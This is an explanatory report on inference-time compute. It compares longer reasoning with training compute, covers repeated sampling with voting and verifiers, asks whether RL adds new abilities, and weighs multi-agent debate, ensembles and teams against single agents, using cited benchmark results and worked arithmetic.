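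In a MIRI fellowship project, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared newer models to see whether longer reasoning would undermine a legal limit on training compute. He grouped published benchmark results by training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

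He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order of magnitude less training, but his token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in compute is even smaller, because a model with less training compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. The comparison also mixes models from different companies and years, so some of the advantage he attributes to training compute may come from better data or newer techniques.

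Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, provide a cleaner comparison. They came out on the same day, and OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at all token budgets. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised its score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more per token. Both models are mixtures of experts. The larger one has 5.1 billion active parameters and the smaller one has 3.6 billion, so the larger one needs only about 40% more arithmetic per token, though it needs much more memory.

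Larger models can be more accurate without writing shorter answers. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used tasks that can be made harder in small steps, such as adding up lists of 2 to 500 numbers. The probability of a correct sum fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list, but it fell more slowly for larger models. The characteristic list length of this decline rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest, increasing by a factor of about 1.6 with each doubling of parameters. Correct answers from large models were still about as long as those from small ones.

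This doesn't necessarily contradict Ruiloba Portilla's result, because he measured how many tokens models needed to reach a given score. A model can reach that score with fewer tokens by solving problems that others fail however long they reason. Laber and colleagues counted only the tokens in correct answers. Their five models also all learned to reason from R1's answers, which may explain why the models wrote about the same amount.

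Suppose one lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and a smaller one trains a model with 10²⁴. If both divide their compute between model size and training text as the Chinchilla study recommends, the second model has about a third as many parameters. If it needs 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score, as in the GPQA comparison, each answer takes about 4.6 times as much compute. If the first model has 40 billion active parameters and writes 1,000 tokens per answer, the smaller lab uses 9 × 10²⁴ fewer FLOP on training but an additional 2.8 × 10¹⁴ on every answer. The extra compute cancels out the reduction in training compute after about 32 billion answers, or after 320 million if the lab runs agents that write 100 times as much.

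Longer reasoning is a good substitute for training compute that a laboratory cannot afford if the laboratory has few users or wants to solve a small number of valuable problems, because the extra reasoning may never cost more than the training it replaced. For a popular service, it eventually does cost more, and every long answer occupies chips that could have served other users. The cheap training run that impressed investors in January 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how many chips a company needs once people use its model.

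If a smaller laboratory matches the score that a rival's better-trained model gets with short answers, the rival can regain the lead by letting its model reason for longer too. On problems where the weaker model has stopped improving, even unlimited tokens may not be enough to catch up. In the FrontierMath tests, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving at lower token budgets than their successors, most of which were still improving at the study's limit.

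## Sampling many answers and choosing one

A developer who can't improve a model's individual attempts at a problem can still have the model make more of them. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A company with enough chips can run them all at once, but how much the extra chips help depends on how a person or program chooses one answer.

### Coverage, majority vote and best-of-k

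Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts include a correct answer is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, at least one of 50 independent attempts will be correct 92% of the time. But the user still has to identify the correct answer. A majority vote selects the most common answer, and best-of-*k* selects an answer that a verifier accepts or scores highest.

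These methods can disagree about the same set of answers. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are right, 8% contain the same mistake, and the rest are scattered. Fifty answers include on average 2.5 right ones and four copies of the mistake, so a vote will more often return the mistake. More samples make this worse, because with 1,000 answers there are about 50 right ones and 80 copies of the mistake, and the vote is almost always wrong.

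Now suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)·*f*).

When *p* and *f* are both 5%, this is 51%. The formula does not include the number of samples, so drawing more only makes the verifier more likely to accept an answer.

| Attempts (5% chance each) | Coverage, or success with a perfect verifier | Success if the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers |
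|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 51% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 51% |

A verifier that accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers would raise the limit from 51% to 98%. On a harder problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the original verifier's limit falls to 17%.

Voting among the accepted answers can help if the verifier's errors are random. In the example, filtering would leave the right answer at 5% of all samples and cut the common mistake from 8% to 0.4%. But a fixed set of software tests makes the same error every time, so if the common mistake passes the tests, all its copies pass and it still wins the vote.

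*DeepSeek-R1* reports that a vote over 16 answers raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 77.9% to 86.7%, using 16 times as much test-time compute. The contest has 30 problems, so the higher score corresponds to 26 of them. If the right answer appears 60% of the time, a vote will almost certainly choose it, but voting doesn't help on a problem where the model usually makes the same mistake.

Voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model on the MATH competition problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, according to *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides by Noam Brown of OpenAI. Brown says the benefit levels off before 100 samples.

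### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far coverage can rise in *Large Language Monkeys*. They used five tasks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), MATH, formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 made 10,000 attempts at each problem. On the software bugs, the older DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each.

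Coverage rose on all five tasks. The DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

Some of the gains may come from lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny open model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH with 10,000 attempts, yet no Pythia model solved a single programming-contest problem with as many attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia's training text contained too little code. Another likely reason is that many MATH answers are small numbers, which a model can guess by chance, while a random program almost never passes a set of tests. Llama's correct answers seem less likely to be guesses, since the team read 105 of its correct solutions to grade-school problems and found valid reasoning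 in over 90%.

For most models and tasks, coverage *c* was close to

*c* = exp(*a* · *k*^*b*),

where *a* and *b* are negative numbers fitted to the data. Drawing this curve through the two results for software bugs gives *a* ≈ −1.84 and *b* ≈ −0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, and Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. For 2,500 attempts it predicts about 70%, so the tenfold increase after 250 would add 14 points. In his Oxford thesis, Bradley Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, used the first 1,000 samples to forecast coverage at 10,000, with an average error of 2.5% when he left out the formal proofs, which fit the curve poorly.

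Models from the same family had coverage curves of similar shape, shifted along the logarithmic axis for the number of samples. A better model therefore needs fewer samples to reach the same coverage, by a roughly constant factor, which is like multiplying its sampling compute by a constant. But each sample from a larger model takes more compute. For a fixed number of FLOP, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion one on MATH, the word problems and the proofs, while the larger model nearly always did better on programming contests.

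Several attempts with a weaker model can also cost less and fix more bugs than one attempt with a stronger model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark and fixed 29.6% of the bugs. One attempt per bug with GPT-4o cost $39 and fixed 24%, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%. All three models used the same software for finding and editing code.

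Better engineering can also make existing chips more productive when a model samples many answers in parallel, because every attempt begins with the same question. Ordinary software makes the chip reload its record of that question for each attempt. Brown describes a method called Hydragen that loads it once for the whole batch and produces up to ten times as much text per second as competing software, without changing the calculation.

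### Choosing the right answer

On MATH, the smaller Llama's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% (126 of 128 problems) with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answers by majority vote, with a learned grader, and by a vote weighted by the grader's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to only 41.4% (53 problems). Voting failed on many problems that the model had answered correctly at least once because the right answers were rare, sometimes one in thousands, and the grader was not good enough to find them.

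The 56% result for software bugs is also coverage. The researchers checked the attempts with the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer fixing a new bug would not have. Brown later had the model write tests, used the test results to narrow ten candidate repairs to the leading ones, and asked a model to choose among those. This closed about half of the gap between a single attempt and full coverage.

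In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that no amount of sampling can make up for a bad enough verifier. They had models write short Python programs for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, accepted the programs that passed the original tests, and then ran those programs through much larger sets of tests. In one task, which asks for the positive numbers in a list, an accepted program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

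Weaker models produced more of these false positives, and a model that resamples until an answer passes can only be as accurate as its accepted answers. If 80% of a weak model's accepted answers are right and a strong model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't match the strong model with any amount of compute. Many of the weaker models tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

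Sampling can even be harmful when wrong answers have serious consequences. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, submitting an answer that passes the check is worthwhile only if such answers are right more than 80% of the time. At that ratio, none of the four Llama and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted benefited from more than five attempts, even with free compute. A model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, so answers that pass later come mostly from hard problems, where false positives are more common.

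The ceiling follows from the arithmetic, but its height depends on the quality of the tests. HumanEval's original tests are sparse, and a company with better ones could draw more samples before they stopped helping. The comparison also gives the strong model only one attempt. If the strong model is sampled repeatedly too, it will usually have a higher ceiling with the same verifier, because its accepted answers are more likely to be correct. Cheap sampling therefore helps a small laboratory less than coverage figures suggest, unless the laboratory has a verifier that its rivals lack.

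### Problems with a sound checker

Formal proof is the clearest exception, as Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that software can check. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a model can make thousands of bad attempts without any passing. The checker may reject or fail to finish checking some good proofs, but then the model only needs to draw more samples.

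For such problems, coverage is the success rate. The proof task in *Large Language Monkeys* has 130 problems, and with enough attempts the smaller Llama solved more of them than GPT-4o with one. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a proof, about 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of finding one. A large fleet can run them in parallel, so here extra chips directly produce results that a small fleet would take much longer to reach.

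Brown lists other suitable areas, including translating programs from one language to another, writing fast code for GPUs and designing chips using simulators. Tests and simulations give less certainty than Lean because they cover only some of the possible cases. Even published tests can be unreliable. In *Large Language Monkeys*, 11.3% of the software bugs had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same repair, and 35 of 122 programming-contest problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

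A Lean checker also can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. If somebody translates a conjecture wrongly, a valid proof may establish something trivial. This risk is small for problems that experts have already stated formally, and the main limit on sampling there is how rare correct proofs are among the samples.

### Whether RL adds ability

If a base model with high coverage already produces the right answer once in 50 attempts, R1-Zero's RL training may only have made that answer more frequent. Researchers call this kind of training RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

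Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark of mathematical and scientific problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts.

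This reversal can happen whenever RL makes a model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose a base model solves problems A and B 10% of the time each, and an RL version solves A 90% of the time and B never. With one attempt per problem, the RL version averages 45% and the base model 10%. With seven or more attempts, the base model has higher coverage, and with 50 it almost always solves both problems, while the RL version still solves only A. In one of the team's training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while coverage at 256 attempts fell.

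Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had reached correct answers by guessing. On grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they found a valid chain of thought for 24 of 25. They also measured how likely the base model was to write the RL model's answers, and found them among its most likely answers. That test used only two AIME problems, too few to support a general claim that RL finds nothing new.

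By contrast, distillation gave a 7-billion-parameter model higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts, because training on R1's answers let it learn methods from a stronger model.

Several later results support the view that RL mostly brings out existing ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a majority vote often matches the best score RL achieves. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined a model's internals and concluded that RL changed which answers the model gave, but not how it represented arithmetic errors.

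The best-known opposing claim comes from ProRL (2025), named for "prolonged RL". According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), ProRL argues that long training makes some problems solvable that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. This is hard to prove with ordinary language models, because a method that never appears in 1,024 samples could still have been in the training text, or could have appeared in the next thousand samples.

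Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this difficulty by creating all the training data themselves. They trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language with rules for replacing one string of letters with another, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, it could turn "bae" directly into "a", which combines those two rules.

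The base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, it reliably solved the hardest problems in 16 attempts. RL first improved the model's ability to apply single rules. Valid shortcuts became common only later and overtook single rules after about 12,500 training steps, so a short run would have missed most of the effect.

Fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers improved results faster at first but soon levelled off. That method copies everything in a successful answer, including false steps that did no harm. GRPO also learns from failed answers, so it suppresses false steps that are more common in them. The team found a similar gain when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. After RL, 16 attempts were enough for it to use valid shortcuts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts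 before.

Making familiar steps more reliable can greatly improve a model's ability to combine them into long solutions. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time, so it finds the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this account of how RL produces abilities that the base model lacked. Even if RL only made existing steps more reliable, reaching the same result by sampling the base model would have been impractical.

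RL does need a model that can already produce suitable steps. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned from worked examples to reason forwards, backwards or both ways. During RL, models that had learned only one direction levelled off at about 50–60% on harder problems and barely improved on problems that needed the other direction. Models that had learned both directions learned when to use each, so RL here improved the choice between existing strategies but did not add a missing one.

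Falling coverage does not rule out new ability either, because a model can learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during RL. A few would be solved by luck, since a problem with a one-in-500 chance of being solved per attempt has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved at least once in the next 256. The paper's stronger evidence is that total coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's when the training updates came only from the hardest group of problems.

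Cheng and colleagues found that coverage fell on some tasks and rose on another in the same model. After RL on mathematics, Qwen3-14B usually had lower coverage than the base model at 1,024 attempts on mathematics tests, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage at 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. But 16 answers are too few to rule out that the base model occasionally uses these strategies, and Cheng and colleagues' mathematical account attributes the wider coverage to a rare strategy becoming more common.

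The disagreement is therefore largely about which problems researchers test and how long they train. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that RL sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its ability. The controlled experiments support this, but they used small models and artificial tasks, so they don't show how much of the largest commercial models' progress came from new combinations of steps.

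### What this means for compute

Where RL only makes a model give correct answers it could already find more often, it replaces repeated sampling. The developer uses extra compute once, in training, and users then need fewer attempts. Users also no longer need a verifier to choose among answers. On questions for which no verifier exists, this matters more than the saved compute. But in these cases, further RL can't go beyond what the base model could find with many samples. As with the RL ceilings described earlier, raising that limit takes a better base model or a stronger model to learn from. A company with few chips can still benefit if somebody publishes a strong base model, as DeepSeek did.

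Where RL can build new abilities, longer training keeps helping, but only on problems that the model sometimes solves by chance. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a group of 16 attempts, the size R1-Zero used, has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. Raising that chance to 63% takes 1,000 attempts per question, or about 19 GPU-hours at R1-Zero's average of 68 GPU-seconds per answer. Making that many attempts once for each of 10,000 questions would cost about $380,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, more than DeepSeek's reported total for R1.

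A large fleet of chips makes such searches practical, but better technique can make many of them unnecessary. If a developer supplies easier problems that teach the individual steps, the model may learn to solve the hard ones without thousands of failures. In the ten-step example, no company could realistically find the full solution by sampling it directly, but training on the parts could take little compute. More chips and better problems then work together, because each improvement in the model makes another set of hard problems worth sampling.

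### Long-running agents and repeated sampling

An agent that works for hours can learn from its failed attempts, which it can't do if each attempt starts fresh. Suppose a fresh attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success. Five fresh attempts succeed 23% of the time. If the agent learns from each failure, so that its chances rise from 5% to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, it succeeds 56% of the time. If it keeps pursuing a bad idea, so that its chances fall from 5% to 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, it succeeds only 14% of the time and would do better to start fresh each time.

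Repeated sampling gives a standard for judging such agents even when answers are scored rather than marked right or wrong. If an agent makes *m* independent attempts in one batch and *n* in another, the best answer is in the first batch with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*), provided there are no ties. A batch with ten times as many attempts therefore contains the best answer about 91% of the time. If an agent learns as it works, a run ten times as long should beat a shorter one more than 91% of the time.

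The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the FrontierMath comparison described earlier, three newer models solved more problems with one long attempt than with ten shorter ones. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that long histories of earlier work eventually overwhelmed agents and made them unstable. It also found that parallel attempts raised coverage, but the agents consistently did worse when they had to choose their own best attempt. A note on measuring ability from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks, gives its author's general assessment, without new measurements, that on most tasks today the returns to extra spending diminish faster for agents than for people.

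Very long tasks leave less choice between sampling many short attempts and making one long one. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, looked at the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, and found that tasks that take people longer also needed more tokens. If a task needs at least ten million tokens, a hundred attempts of one million each will all fail, although together they use ten times as much compute.

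The choice also affects how a company can use its chips. Noam Brown points out that a chain of thought has to proceed step by step, so waiting time eventually becomes the bottleneck, while parallel attempts finish sooner but use compute less efficiently. A company with many chips can accept that inefficiency when it needs an answer quickly and has a good verifier. When each step of a task depends on the last, extra chips let the company run more such tasks at once but do little to speed up any one of them.

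## Groups of agents and debate

In repeated sampling, each attempt is separate. A company with spare chips can instead let its agents share what they find, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes or finish a large task sooner. Groups of agents can be arranged in three basic ways. In an ensemble, several agents answer the same question without communicating, and a vote or some other rule combines their answers. In a multi-agent debate, the agents answer, read one another's answers and revise their own over some rounds. In a team, the agents divide the task, usually under a lead agent that assigns the parts and combines the results.

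### What each arrangement costs

If each answer takes *L* tokens, an ensemble of *n* agents writes *n* · *L* tokens. In a debate with *d* rounds of revision, each agent answers once and then rewrites its answer *d* times, so the group writes (*d* + 1) · *n* · *L* tokens. If each agent reads all the others' latest answers before each revision, the group also reads *d* · *n* · (*n* − 1) · *L* tokens. The table assumes answers of 1,000 tokens and two rounds of revision.

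| Agents | Ensemble: tokens written | Debate: tokens written | Debate: tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 1,740,000 |

Reading takes less chip time per token than writing, but the total amount of reading grows with the square of the number of agents, so it eventually takes most of the chip time. A sparse debate avoids this because each agent reads only a few others.

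The table also shows why a fair test must give debate and voting equal compute. Five agents that each revise their answers twice write as much as 15 agents that answer once, so comparing a five-agent debate with a five-agent vote gives the debate at least three times as much compute.

How much compute a team of agents uses depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) count up to *k* model calls for a single agent and about *r* · *n* · *k* + *r* for a lead agent directing *n* workers over *r* rounds. If the task divides cleanly, each worker needs far fewer calls than a single agent would, and the team uses little extra compute. Otherwise, the workers repeat one another's steps and the lead agent uses tokens to sort out the results.

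### Correlated votes

Voting works because independent errors tend to cancel out. Copies of one model share their training, so they often make the same error.

Count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let each be right with probability *p*. The average of *n* independent votes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If every pair of votes has a correlation of *r*, each of the *n*(*n* − 1) pairings adds a covariance of *r* · *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of the average becomes

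*p*(1 − *p*) · (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*) / *n*.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this result to work out how many independent votes would have the same variance:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*).

| Votes | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.3 | Worth at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

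If the correlation between votes is *r*, any number of them is worth at most 1/*r* independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten votes provide most of the benefit, and the next 990 add little.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with those of 100 people. The models' errors coincided so often that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones, which implies an average correlation of around 0.44. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software had a correlation of about 0.52, making their votes worth 1.6 independent ones. However, the 0.52 measures agreement between the models' outputs, which includes agreement on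 correct answers.

The formula describes how much the share of right votes varies, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that this can be a poor guide to how often the majority is right. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, each agent is right 60% of the time, and the correlation is 0.3 because all the agents copy one common answer on 30% of questions. On the rest they answer independently, so the majority of a large group is almost always right. The group's overall accuracy approaches 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 100% = 88%, far above the 65% for three independent votes.

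The same correlation can arise because some questions are harder than others. If each agent is right 79% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 22% of the time on the remaining third, its average accuracy is still 60% and the correlation is still 0.3. But a large vote gets the hard third wrong every time, so its accuracy can't exceed 67%. Copies of one model probably resemble this second case more, because they lack the same knowledge. This similarity would also explain why voting on competition mathematics gained less than a point between 100 and 10,000 samples in the experiment in the previous section.

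### The early results

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) drew attention to debate between language models in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They gave the same question to several copies of ChatGPT, showed each copy the others' answers and asked it for an updated response. Most of their experiments used three agents and two rounds.

| Method | Arithmetic with six numbers (%) | Grade-school word problems, GSM8K (%) |
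|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| Single agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 |

Debate also raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 71.1%. In some examples all the agents began with a wrong answer and ended with the right one, though a vote on their first answers could not have produced it. Prompts that made the agents slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

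These results do not show that debate was the better use of compute, because the debaters wrote at least twice as many answers as the voters. Debate's four-point lead over voting on GSM8K is also about the size of the standard error, though its lead in arithmetic is too large to dismiss as noise.

*More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sampled one model repeatedly and chose the answer by vote. Its "agents" are these separate samples, which never communicate. Programs rarely match exactly, so for those it chose the one whose text most resembled the others. With 40 samples, accuracy rose by 12 to 24 points on GSM8K, 6 to 10 on MATH, 5 to 11 on MMLU, 4 to 9 on the programming test HumanEval and 1 to 4 on a chess task.

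In the best-known result, voting among 40 answers raised the GSM8K score of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 35% to 59%, above the 54% that the 70-billion version scored with a single answer. But 40 answers take about 7.4 times as much compute as one answer of the same length from the larger model, and even the 15 that brought the two roughly level take 2.8 times as much. Voting also raised the larger model's score to 74%.

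Li and colleagues also ran debates, with mixed results. On GSM8K, debate raised GPT-3.5's score from 73% to 83%, close to the 85% it reached with 40 votes. On HumanEval, debate cut GPT-3.5's score from 67% to 18%, and both Llama models fell to zero. They think mixing in other agents' answers broke the logic of the code.

### Debate against voting

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of having them debate. They had five copies of a small open model answer questions from seven benchmarks, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two to five rounds of debate. The table gives average accuracy across the benchmarks.

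| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| The same, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The vote did best on average with both models, although it used the least compute of any group method. A comparison at equal compute would have given the vote more samples. Longer debates did worse than shorter ones, and with Qwen they did worse than a single agent.

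The averages depend heavily on one benchmark, arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% by voting and 76% after two rounds of debate. Without arithmetic, Qwen averaged 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with debate, while Llama still did about 2.5 points better with voting. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested on two benchmarks, also did about equally well with either method. The more cautious reading is that debate usually did no better than voting and occasionally did much worse.

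Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and assume the agent picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

An urn with three red balls and two blue ones behaves in the same way. Let red stand for the right answer. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back together with another of the same colour. With probability 3/5 the share of red rises to 4/6, and with probability 2/5 it falls to 3/6. The expected share afterwards is

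3/5 · 4/6 + 2/5 · 3/6 = 3/5,

exactly what it was before. A process whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale. In this model, some debates drift towards the truth and others away from it, but on average an agent's belief in the right answer does not change.

Debate can reduce the accuracy of the final vote because the agents' answers stop being independent. Five independent agents that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time. If debate brings them all to one answer and leaves their individual accuracy at 80%, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

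The conclusion depends on the assumption that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If an agent can recognise a good argument that it failed to find itself, expected accuracy should rise. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round, which suggests that their models had little of this ability.

They also tried to steer debate toward correct answers. When they froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, the average for Qwen rose to about 82%, but that requires knowing the right answer. Two practical versions used the majority instead. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority, and in the other, it sometimes adopted the majority's answer. Both averaged around 76%, which beat ordinary debate but not the plain vote. Debate is therefore limited, like repeated sampling, by the lack of a reliable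 verifier.

### A second look without a second agent

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether debaters learn from one another. They named the effect after a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Groups of up to 30 agents, mostly small open models, answered independently and then revised their answers twice. In the two control conditions, each agent saw either its own previous answer or answers to unrelated questions instead of its peers' answers.

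Revising helped by up to 18 points, but agents that saw only their own answers came within three points of those that took part in a real debate. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkward numbers, even the irrelevant answers worked about as well as an agent's own. So in groups of identical models, most of the supposed gain from debate came from answering the question again. A single agent can do that by reasoning for longer, without reading 29 other answers.

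Debate also made the agents more alike. On GSM-Hard, their agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 means that all give the same answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the change with

agreement after debate ≈ 1 − (1 − *ρ*₀) · (1 − *α*)^(*kτ*),

where *ρ*₀ is the initial agreement, *k* the number of peers each agent reads, *τ* the number of revisions and *α* the chance of adopting the commonest answer from any one peer. Only the product *kτ* matters, so reading four peers twice has about the same effect as reading two peers four times. Rearranging who reads whom, with the same total amount of reading, does little to preserve independent opinions.

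Thirty debaters on GSM-Hard produced answers as varied as those of 1.8 independent agents, compared with about six in the control conditions. On difficult MMLU questions, the debaters' answers were no more varied than a single agent's. Agents that are all correct also agree, so low variety is not necessarily a fault. But when Bertalanič and Fortuna measured whether the agents were correct on the same questions, the benefit of adding agents levelled off in every condition, with or without debate.

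Mixing three different models in equal numbers was the only change tested that lowered the upper limit on redundancy. But including a weaker model can hurt a group more than the added variety helps. In a web-search test by Kim and colleagues, mixed groups under a lead agent scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups of only the stronger model. Mixed debates scored two points higher, mostly because of the stronger member.

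*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with groups at equal compute, measured in thinking tokens. It tested Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models on questions that require combining several facts. A single agent matched or beat all five group designs, which included debates, ensembles and teams with divided subtasks. Such questions favour a single agent because each step needs the result of the previous one. Groups had an advantage only when the single agent's use of its context, the text available to it, deteriorated beyond a certain point.

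### Teams that divide the work

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six benchmarks that require many steps and tool use. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent group, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs. In a centralised group, a lead agent assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised group, agents debate each other. A hybrid group has a lead agent and some direct exchange between workers. The percentages for groups are relative to the single agent's success rate.

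| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information online) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks with many tools) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
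| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
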